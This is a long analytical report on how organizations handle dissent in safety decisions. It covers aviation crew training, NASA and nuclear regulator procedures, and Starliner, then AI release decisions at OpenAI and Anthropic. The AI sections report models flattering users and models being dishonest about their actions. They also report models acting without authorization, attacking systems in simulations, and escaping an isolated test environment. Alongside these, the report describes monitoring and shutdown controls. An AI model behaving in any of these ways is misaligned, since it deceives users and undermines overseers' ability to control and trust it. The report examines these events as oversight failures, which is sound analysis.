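Many first officers never get past the first two steps. In 1982 an Air Florida jet took off from Washington, D.C. in a snowstorm with ice on its wings and a false engine reading. The first officer said more than once that something was not right, but the captain continued the takeoff, and 78 people died. Under a common airline rule, a pilot who gets no proper response after two challenges assumes the other pilot is incapacitated and takes over. With this rule, the first officer does not have to decide whether the captain is incompetent.

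Airlines have also made it easier to notice when a crew fails to act. They set fixed points in the approach, such as 500 feet above the ground, at which the airplane's speed, rate of descent and configuration must be within stated limits. If any of these is outside its limits, the crew must go around. The first officer then knows exactly when to speak up, and can point to a limit that both pilots agreed to before the flight.

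### Whether the training works

Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of crew training in 2001. Pilots generally liked the training, and it improved their attitudes and their behavior in simulators. The reviewers could not establish whether it reduced accidents. Accidents are so rare that a direct test would take an enormous number of flights. A 2008 meta-analysis of 16 studies by Paul O'Connor and colleagues found large effects on attitudes and behavior.

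Accident trends do not settle the question either. According to the NTSB, the passenger death rate fell from 0.42 per million boardings in 1970 to 1978 to 0.18 in 1986 to 1988. But in 1990 the NTSB was still asking the FAA to make the training compulsory, so other improvements probably account for much of the decline.

Trained crews still sometimes stay silent. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, examined 169 accidents involving major airlines between 1983 and 1995 and concluded that pilots had failed to apply the training's principles in about 15 of them. In a 1994 crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, which killed 37 people, the first officer did not question a wrong order from the captain.

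United Airlines flight 232 lost all its hydraulic controls over Iowa in 1989. The captain, Al Haynes, let a training pilot who was travelling as a passenger work the throttles while the crew shared the other tasks. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived a crash landing that many experts had expected nobody to survive. Haynes credited crew resource management training. This is only one case, but it shows that the training can help a captain get help from someone outside the crew, as well as help juniors object.

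The evidence that the training changes behavior is good, and a few days of it cost little compared with an accident, so it was reasonable for airlines to adopt it without proof that it prevents crashes.

### Formal dissent at NASA and the nuclear regulator

Engineers reviewing a spacecraft have more time than pilots do, so NASA chose a written procedure. After the Columbia accident, it gave senior engineering, safety and medical staff "technical authority", with funding and reporting lines separate from the projects they oversee. A project manager cannot waive one of their technical requirements without their agreement. These staff can therefore act as an internal check, unlike Columbia's safety representatives, who only listened and agreed.

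At NASA, anyone on a project who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a formal dissent. If they dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, along with their positions and reasons, and present them together to the next manager up. The dissenter can appeal as far as the administrator. At Thiokol in 1986, such a rule would have sent Boisjoly's objection to NASA in writing, instead of leaving NASA to interpret silence on a conference call.

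In June 2006, NASA's top safety official, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, used their new position to recommend against the next shuttle launch because foam could still break off from parts of the fuel tank. O'Connor had previously deferred to the shuttle's managers about photographs of Columbia. Michael Griffin, the administrator, decided to launch anyway. O'Connor and Scolese recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle.

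The shuttle's safe return is weak evidence about who was right. The three men seem to have agreed on most of the facts and disagreed about how much risk was acceptable, which was Griffin's decision. Unlike Aldrich in 1986, Griffin knew about the objection when he decided to launch.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a similar procedure for "differing professional opinions". An employee who disagrees with a decision submits a written case. A panel of usually three people, including one from a list the employee suggests, reviews the case and reports to a senior manager. The employee can appeal. A separate procedure lets staff record their disagreement with a document before the agency issues it.

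The NRC has thousands of staff, but they file only a few differing opinions a year. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that the plant should not operate until its owner had shown that it could withstand newly discovered earthquake risks. The review panel disagreed, and the NRC rejected his appeal in 2014. The plant kept running throughout the process. Peck got written reasons from people who had studied his argument, but the procedure gave him no power to stop anything.

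A low number of filings could mean that staff settle most disagreements informally or that they are afraid to file. In an internal 2018 NRC study of reprisals, some employees who had used the procedures believed that doing so had hurt their appraisals or assignments. Even if those employees were mistaken, colleagues who hear about their experiences will hesitate to file.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, wrote in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that open retaliation at NASA for raising a safety concern was "exceedingly unlikely" and that it had seen no evidence of any. It also said that it watches for dismissive or disrespectful responses to such concerns. Interviews about the flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule later revealed many such responses.

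### The Starliner crew flight of 2024

Starliner first launched with astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on June 5, 2024. As it approached the space station, five thrusters failed and the capsule briefly could not move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked. For most of the summer, NASA and Boeing argued about whether the capsule was safe enough to bring the astronauts home.

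In August, NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, said at a briefing that he was concentrating on "combating organizational silence", even if it slowed decisions. Reporters had heard rumors of formal dissents, but NASA officials replied that there was no consensus yet to dissent from, The Space Review reported. Later that month NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. It landed in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

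NASA's handling of the flight at first looked like a success for the reforms, and the safety panel commended it, as Tribou reports in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. NASA then appointed an independent team to investigate, and published the team's report in February 2026 with parts blacked out. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes the findings, which draw on 66 interviews about how people made decisions. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One said that arguing against the prevailing view felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Others described yelling in meetings.

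Joey Roulette of Reuters quotes another interviewee as saying there was no clear path for resolving conflicts between the teams. NASA did have a formal dissent process, but people could use it only to object to a decision, and for weeks nobody had made one. People with doubts had to win the argument in meeting after meeting. The meetings had no published agenda, so staff attended all of them in case one was decisive, and technical teams said they had too little time to analyze the data.

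The safety panel traced part of the confusion to NASA's failure to declare a "mishap" or "high-visibility close call" after Starliner's thrusters failed. Such a declaration would have moved responsibility for the investigation to NASA's safety office, according to the Ars Technica article *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Without one, many staff believed their only goal was to find a way to return the crew on Starliner. NASA had declared a close call after Starliner's first uncrewed flight, in 2019, so its managers knew how to use the rule.

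In its next annual report, the panel asked NASA to require such declarations for any event that affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. This seems right, because a manager who hopes a flight will succeed has a reason to delay declaring that something went wrong. The rule should depend on what happened to the spacecraft and leave the manager no choice.

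The rules worked less well before the launch. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first one had suggested that they could get hotter than their qualified limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving these problems. According to the investigators, NASA mischaracterized the severity of the danger when it made that decision. The decision resembles NASA's acceptance of O-ring erosion before the Challenger accident, and NASA made it despite having a separate technical authority.

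The investigators gave three root causes. NASA had taken a "hands-off approach" to the contract and so lacked detailed knowledge of the capsule, Boeing had not integrated the thrusters properly into the design, and NASA's program had accepted more risk because it wanted two companies able to fly astronauts. Roulette reports that officials were also reluctant to challenge Boeing's interpretations because they worried the company might drop out. NASA has acknowledged that the goal of having two providers influenced engineering decisions. A right to dissent does little for engineers who know too little about a contractor's design to see what to object to.

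On the way down, a thruster failed on the empty crew capsule, leaving a single thruster to control one axis. The investigators wrote that losing that thruster too would have killed a crew. It kept working, so Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived, but NASA was right not to take the risk. The dissenters therefore got the right result, in what one interviewee called "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in".

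These interviews took place months after the flight, when everyone knew how it had ended, and people who had opposed using Starliner had reason to remember how hard it was to be heard. Still, several people complained about unprofessional behavior without being asked about it. Roberto, who had studied the Columbia accident with two colleagues, thought many of the same problems had returned (*NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, 2026). NASA does not plan to put astronauts on Starliner again until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

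### Assigned and sincere dissenters

When nobody objects, a manager can appoint a devil's advocate to argue the other side. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested this practice in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). They compared discussion groups in which one member sincerely held a minority view with groups in which the experimenters had openly assigned someone to argue for it. They also varied what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. The other members thought of more and better solutions when the dissent was sincere than when it was assigned, even if they knew the advocate believed the assigned position.

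In a related experiment, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. People may feel they have considered the other side once someone has acted it out for them. A devil's advocate also risks nothing by objecting, whereas a colleague who objects sincerely and suffers socially for it gives the others a reason to wonder what that colleague has seen.

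Assigned dissent has done better in other experiments. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found in 1986 that groups with devil's advocates made better recommendations on a business case than groups that sought consensus, though the consensus groups enjoyed the work more. A devil's advocate is therefore probably better than no dissent but worse than genuine dissent. All these studies used short discussions among people with no specialist knowledge of the problem. In a launch review, an advocate who knew nothing about rubber could repeat general objections but would be unlikely to discover that the supplier had changed the rubber.

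A manager cannot order people to disagree sincerely, but can find out who already does by asking before the meeting.

### Written judgments before discussion

Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions with numerical answers, and let some of them see other people's estimates before revising their own. Their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. A manager who saw the revised answers would have taken the agreement as evidence that they were right.

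Discussion can still help if people commit to an answer first. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires to write down answers to general-knowledge questions. The participants then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on joint answers. The average of just four groups' joint answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's initial answers.

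In the Delphi method, experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the others' estimates and often their reasons, and then revise. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi did better than ordinary discussion in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two. It also did better than a simple average of first estimates in 12 of 16 studies.

This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most of the rules in this section, though it mostly concerns quantities such as populations and dates. A safety review also has to keep the outlying estimates. If eight engineers put the chance of a leak at 1 in 10,000 and a ninth puts it at 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 90, which matches nobody's estimate, so the manager should ask the ninth engineer why theirs is so much higher.

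Writing down first judgments also takes only a few minutes once people have examined the work, and it does not require anyone to interrupt a superior.

### Delays, false alarms and rituals

An organization that lets people stop work has to accept that most stops will be unnecessary. Suppose a crash does 10,000 times as much harm as an abandoned landing. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a crash is above 1 in 10,000. A sailor who stops only when the chance is 1 in 100 is far too reluctant to stop, yet 99 of every 100 of those stops will look like mistakes. An officer who judged sailors by how often they were right would teach them to wait too long. The Navy's rule against punishing mistaken stops therefore matters as much as the authority to stop.

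The same calculation gives a different answer when stopping is expensive. If a stop costs a tenth as much as the accident, stopping is worthwhile only when the chance of an accident is above 1 in 10. A rule that lets anybody stop the work on a hunch will then do more harm than good.

Stopping can also be the more dangerous choice. When Starliner's thrusters failed near the space station, backing away or returning to Earth at once might have made the problem worse, and the investigators praised the decision to continue and dock. An airliner that keeps circling will eventually run out of fuel, as the one near Portland did. Before an organization gives people the right to stop an operation, it needs to work out what state the operation would be left in.

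Delay can do harm even when the work is safe to interrupt. Starliner's stay was planned for 8 to 14 days but lasted 93, and SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) puts the cost of the flight's problems to NASA at about $200 million. Most of that was due to the defective thrusters, not the debate about them. But repeated short delays can wear people out. Because the launch date kept slipping, the program spent 41 months of the five years before the crew flight, or about two-thirds of the time, within six months of a scheduled launch.

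Dissent can also become a ritual. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House, wrote in 1968 that officials had turned George Ball, a senior opponent of escalating the Vietnam War, into the government's resident devil's advocate. They regularly asked for his objections and listened politely. Ball could feel he had done his duty, the others could feel they had heard the other side, and the escalation continued. A review chair who ends every meeting by asking for objections may get the same result. An organization can check for this by counting how many objections in the past year's reviews led to a new test, a changed design or a delay. If none did, either the work was unusually good or asking for objections had become a formality.

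## Two release decisions at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT even though some of its expert testers thought the new version felt slightly wrong. It withdrew the update within days. In September 2026, it decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did badly in tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions.

### The GPT-4o update

A week after the 2025 release, OpenAI published a detailed account of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health, especially since many had begun asking ChatGPT for personal advice.

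OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For this update, OpenAI tested several small changes separately and then combined them. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

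The combined model then went through four kinds of review.

| Review | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model behaved in use, in the judgment of experienced model designers | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |
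| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm that a malicious user could do, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| A/B tests, which compare versions on real users | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of the four measured sycophancy. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

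OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI now says that releasing the update was the wrong decision.

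### Deferring to a metric

People can defer to a metric much as they defer to a colleague, by accepting the score without checking whether it measures what they need to know. The account leaves unclear who made the decision and whether the scores changed the testers' minds. The testers deferred if the scores persuaded them, but if they still had doubts, the company overruled them. Either way, the people who had spent the most time with the model had evidence that the scores left out.

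The A/B tests were also not independent of the training, because user ratings helped train the model and were among the things the tests measured. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and a test based on ratings then counts the flattery as an improvement. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes a prompt and judges the response. ChatGPT users do this when they rate their own conversations, and although they know best whether they like an answer, they are not the best authority on whether it is good for them.

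Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault in its behavior, and that testers say something feels off about half of the faulty updates and a fifth of the sound ones. With these invented figures, an update that testers warn about has a 22% chance of being faulty, up from 10%. A good A/B result is less reassuring the more often faulty updates also get one.

| Faulty updates with a good A/B result | Sound updates with a good A/B result | Chance of a fault after the warning and a good result |
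|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 22% |
| 95% | 80% | 25% |

If users notice the fault and dislike it, as in the top row, a good result is a sound reason to go ahead. If they don't notice it, the result is no evidence either way about the fault. If they enjoy it, as many people enjoy flattery, a good result is a slight reason to worry more. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. If none of them depended on the fault, good scores on all of them would still leave the chance at 22%.

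### The case for releasing it

The warning was vague. Some of the testers were more concerned about tone and style, which are partly matters of taste. Lambert wrote that models that seem odd are common, and that testers can talk themselves into believing a model is good or bad. He also thought it natural for researchers and engineers to trust measurements over gut feelings. A company that held back every update somebody disliked might never release one.

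A mistaken release was also much easier to undo than a mistaken rocket launch, since OpenAI could restore the old version in a day. And the users' approval may have been partly justified. Lambert suggested the new version might have been a better assistant for most purposes and bad only for personal reflection and debate. Some of his acquaintances in the field suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose, but he blamed an error in training and evaluation.

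These are good reasons not to cancel an update on the testers' word alone, but weaker reasons not to delay it a few days to find out what the testers had noticed. In the invented example, where the chance of a fault is 22%, waiting is worthwhile if releasing a faulty update is more than about 3.6 times as bad as delaying a sound one. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, so it had no public release date to miss.

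Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over testers' vibe checks. That is mostly right, but always deferring to the testers would be no better, because they had also missed the sycophancy, or at least had not named it. Lambert suspected that staff at AI companies often use carefully written prompts or special versions of a model, so they may not see what an ordinary user sees.

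### Making a vague warning usable

The testers' skill was largely tacit, meaning they could recognize a fault before they could describe it. Before the Challenger launch, Roger Boisjoly could not put a number on the danger either, but he could name the part, the temperature and what he expected to go wrong. The testers could say only that "it feels off," which gave the decision-makers at OpenAI nothing to investigate.

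A tester in this position can save the conversations that gave the impression so that colleagues can look for what they have in common. If several of them show the model praising a poor business plan, for example, someone could have the model assess the same plan many times, telling it in half the cases that the user loves the plan and in the other half that the user has doubts. If the verdict changes with the user's opinion, the company has a measurement of sycophancy, and the testers' impressions are what led it to look for one.

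It would also help to know how many testers were worried, and how worried they were before they saw the A/B results. A company could record these first impressions for every update and compare them with what happened after release. Serious faults are rare, so it would take years to learn how many of them testers catch, but the company would soon learn whether testers complain about nearly everything.

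Here too, the burden of proof fell on the testers. OpenAI asked whether their impressions were enough to stop a release that the numbers supported. It could instead have asked whether any of those numbers would have been different if the testers were right.

### What OpenAI promised

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to treat behavior, including deception, unreliability and personality, as a possible reason to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of minor updates.

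OpenAI seems to have made behavior a reason to block a model. In 2025, it used its tests for deception mostly to track progress, and they did not directly block releases. By September 2026, its safety overview for the GPT-6 Astra model described a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Alignment here means how well a model does what people want it to do. A model that behaved badly enough could therefore fail this evaluation before OpenAI's staff began to use it.

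There is much less evidence about the promise to act on qualitative signals. There seems to be no public case of OpenAI holding back a model with good scores because its testers had a bad feeling. The company may still have kept its promise, since it would have little reason to announce the delay of an update nobody was expecting.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported on September 28 that the company had dropped the release after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing.

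According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission and at times using outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. The two faults are more dangerous together, because users cannot undo an action they never authorized if the model does not tell them about it.

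Jain told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. In both of OpenAI's cases, the fault was closely related to something the company wanted, since pleasing users and persistence are both usually good in an assistant. But in 2026 OpenAI had a test that measured the harmful behavior separately, so nobody had to rely on a tester's impression to argue for stopping.

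Beaumont attributes the decision to OpenAI without saying who made it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. But the policy mainly covers dangerous capabilities, and it is not clear that a model's dishonesty would go through the same steps. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting the policy in August 2026.

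Jain's comparison with the previous model does not show how strict the standard was. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on the day of the announcement that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had invented identities to deceive software developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects, though it often seemed to recognize that it was in a simulation. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. If a company asks only whether each model is worse than the last, it can come to accept the last one's faults, much as NASA came to accept damaged O-rings.

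### Stricter requirements

OpenAI's statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) sets requirements for three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. It tests a model's alignment before staff use it and monitors the model closely once they do. Models released to the public need safeguards against misuse and misbehavior.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news summary, reports that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. In research, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An automatic stop doesn't require anyone to win an argument first, but it works only for dangers that someone has already thought of.

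OpenAI has also begun to shift the burden of proof. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day of the GPT-6.1 decision, argues that the company should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, a worried tester would no longer have to prove that a model was dangerous, at least during training. The paper calls full safety cases, the structured arguments used in the aviation and nuclear industries, an "aspirational north star".

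The testers' kind of skill fits less clearly into these plans. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) begins, "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." It describes fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to bring out bad behavior, and explains the limits of each. Auditing probably leaves the most room for someone to follow up a hunch. A company that needs measurements to show that a model has improved can still accept an unmeasured worry as a reason to delay a release.

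### Why the contrast proves little

OpenAI may have learned to listen to its experts between the two decisions, but the 2026 decision was also easier. The researchers had failing test scores, so the company did not have to decide whether to act on a bad feeling despite good scores. And a model that takes unauthorized actions can do more obvious damage than one that flatters people.

OpenAI was also under far more scrutiny. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused some training that August after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. A week before the GPT-6.1 decision, OpenAI paused training again after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Releasing a model that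 had just failed tests for the same kind of behavior would have been very hard to defend.

Waiting also had fairly small downsides for OpenAI, which intended to build later versions on the same base model and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But the decision came the day before the company's annual developer conference, and Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

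Jackson credited OpenAI for the decision but thought it should not have been OpenAI's to make, because every AI company has a financial incentive to release the best model first. He wanted governments to assess new models and decide whether they are safe enough. Outside assessors would be less exposed to that incentive, but they would need to run their own tests. If they relied on the company's results, they could miss whatever the company had not thought to measure, as the FAA did with MCAS.

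## Anthropic's staff survey on whether a model could replace a researcher

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do a junior researcher's job. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for models that reach certain capability thresholds. A model crosses one of these, AI R&D-4, if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic watches for this ability because AI that does AI research could speed up progress so much that the company's ways of assessing and reducing risk stop working. It concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, mainly because of a survey of 16 of its staff.

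### Tests the model had outgrown

Anthropic had also built automated "rule-out" tests, using tasks that any model able to do the job should manage. A model that fails them is not ready, but one that passes may still lack something the job requires. Opus 4.6 passed most of them, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. In one, it sped up a piece of code 427-fold. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. On a set of scaled-down research projects, it scored 0.612, just above the 0.6 cutoff below which Anthropic would have concluded that it had not reached the threshold.

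Opus 4.6 still failed a few tests, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. Anthropic's records of everyday use also contained many tasks that it failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. But the company wrote that its determination rested "primarily" on the survey.

The tests were not fully independent of the model either. Under time pressure, staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the test software and analyze the results. Anthropic thought this posed little danger with Opus 4.6, but warned that teams might start accepting code changes they did not fully understand.

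### One question for 16 people

Anthropic asked staff whether better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that organizes its work) could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The company included people in general research and maintenance roles because earlier surveys had covered only the heaviest users. It did not decide in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold.

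| First answer | Staff |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely with three months of improvements | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Several of the five who did not answer "unlikely" had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their choice. For example, some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The final count was 0 of 16.

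Anthropic disclosed the first answers and the follow-ups in the system card. The survey entry in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, gives only the outcome: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

That was not quite accurate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed this part of the Risk Report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. One of the five had never directly said that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggests saying instead that one participant did not answer directly and that the other 15, after the follow-ups, put the chance below 50%.

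### What "less than 50%" can hide

The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so nobody could say they thought the chance was tiny. Suppose the 15 respondents had held one of these invented sets of views.

| Estimates of the 15 staff | Average | Result of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| All say 1% | 1% | 15 of 15 "unlikely" |
| All say 40% | 40% | 15 of 15 "unlikely" |
| Twelve say 1%, three say 49% | About 11% | 15 of 15 "unlikely" |

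In the second row, everyone thinks there is a substantial chance that the model could soon do a junior researcher's job, yet the result still looks like unanimous agreement that the model is below the threshold. In the third row, three people are far more worried than their colleagues, but nobody knows to ask them why.

A 50% cutoff also treats missing the threshold and taking extra precautions needlessly as equally bad. If everyone's estimate is 40%, the precautions are worthwhile as long as the first mistake is more than 1.5 times as bad as the second. METR recommended adding an answer such as "<1% chance", or letting people write any percentage.

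### Follow-ups with five people

Anthropic had good reason to contact people who seemed to have misunderstood the question, but some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" could have misunderstood it too. Because Anthropic contacted only the five who gave other answers, its follow-up could correct mistakes in only one direction.

Suppose that four of the 16 think replacement is likely and 12 think it is unlikely, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Six people then answer "likely", three of them by mistake. If the company contacts only those six to check their answers, the count falls to three. If it contacts all 16, it gets the correct count of four. Following up only with people who answered "likely" can therefore understate concern even if nobody pressures them.

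METR also pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. It rated this a minor issue.

The five could reasonably defer to the colleagues running the survey about what the threshold meant, but deferring to them about whether the model met it would have defeated the purpose of asking. Anthropic's phrase "more pessimistic views upon reflection" could describe someone who reconsidered the evidence or someone who gave way to a colleague, so it is worth keeping the answers people wrote before any discussion alongside their final ones.

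The survey's wording may have influenced all 16 respondents. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the level of safeguards at stake, and Anthropic told staff at the start that their answers were a main input on ruling that level "out or in". The main question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do, but considered it a minor issue too.

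### Asking users for a forecast

The staff knew what the job involved and how well Opus 4.6 had done parts of it. They said it lacked "taste", struggled to change its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large bodies of code. Several also thought it had enough "raw power" for the job, since with some help it sometimes finished a task in less than a day that would take an entry-level researcher a week.

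But the main question was what the model could do with tools that nobody had built yet, and people learn only a limited amount about that from using a model every day. In the code-speedup test, Opus 4.6's best result was a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Someone who had worked only with the standard tools could have accurately described the performance they saw and still greatly underestimated what the model could do.

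METR was especially skeptical that people could judge the upper limits of a model they had not used much. Its controlled trials with software developers had also made it doubt that people are good at judging how AI affects their work. Anthropic staff estimated that Opus 4.6 increased their productivity by anywhere from 30% to 700%. Some of that range probably reflects differences between jobs, but it is hard to tell how much.

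Choosing better respondents would have been difficult. Anthropic noted that people who rarely use a model cannot have an informed opinion of it, while those who use it most may do work that is unusually easy to automate. It might have helped to ask researchers what the model still got wrong, and then ask the engineers who build scaffolds how many of those faults they could fix in three months.

### Why METR accepted the conclusion

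METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it thought the Risk Report's evidence was inadequate, and that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen no other evidence. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. This is better evidence than the survey, but it came after the release, so Anthropic could not have used it in February.

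METR also objected to the argument itself. A model that cannot replace researchers might still carry out all the experiments and analysis while people choose the direction, and that alone could speed up AI progress enormously. Anthropic had also assumed, without arguing for it, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought this was likely but wanted to see the evidence.

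In Anthropic's defense, the survey's threshold was lower than the Risk Report's, which was automating nearly all of a company's research. Even if two respondents were right that Opus 4.6 could already do an entry-level job, it could still have been far from replacing everyone.

The survey also made little practical difference to the safeguards. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed a certain level of security, which it already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had promised to write such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5 so that it would not have to depend on such subjective judgments. It published the report for Opus 4.6 within days of the release. In the system card, Anthropic described the model as in a "gray zone" where "clean rule-out is difficult".

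Anthropic sensibly avoided relying on weak evidence for the release. But the Risk Report's claim that the risk was "very low" depended on the survey, which was far too weak to support it.

### The limits of METR's review

Anthropic's agreement with METR let it redact sensitive information and, because the review process was still a pilot, veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR published its criticisms. A veto would have been hard to hide, because Anthropic had allowed METR to tell people throughout that a review was under way. Still, reviewers who know that a company can block their work have a reason to soften it. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, though METR wrote that the pilot was not designed to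 provide "robust accountability".

METR also depended on Anthropic for much of what it knew about the survey. It saw the questions and details of the follow-ups. It learned that an answer was missing because Anthropic, in correspondence, told it about the fifth person, which a reader could not have learned from the Risk Report.

METR published two versions of its review, one of the Risk Report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections. The corrections included mentioning the missing answer and restoring the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements in scaffolding. METR asked readers to use the first version.

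### How Anthropic decided about later models

By April 2026, when Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it was using a different threshold. To meet it, a model had to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6 and beat the best human results on the old tests.

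Anthropic surveyed 18 staff this time. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on scaffolding. The company suspected that these numbers would fall if it followed up with respondents, but it did not follow up, which was an improvement over its earlier approach.

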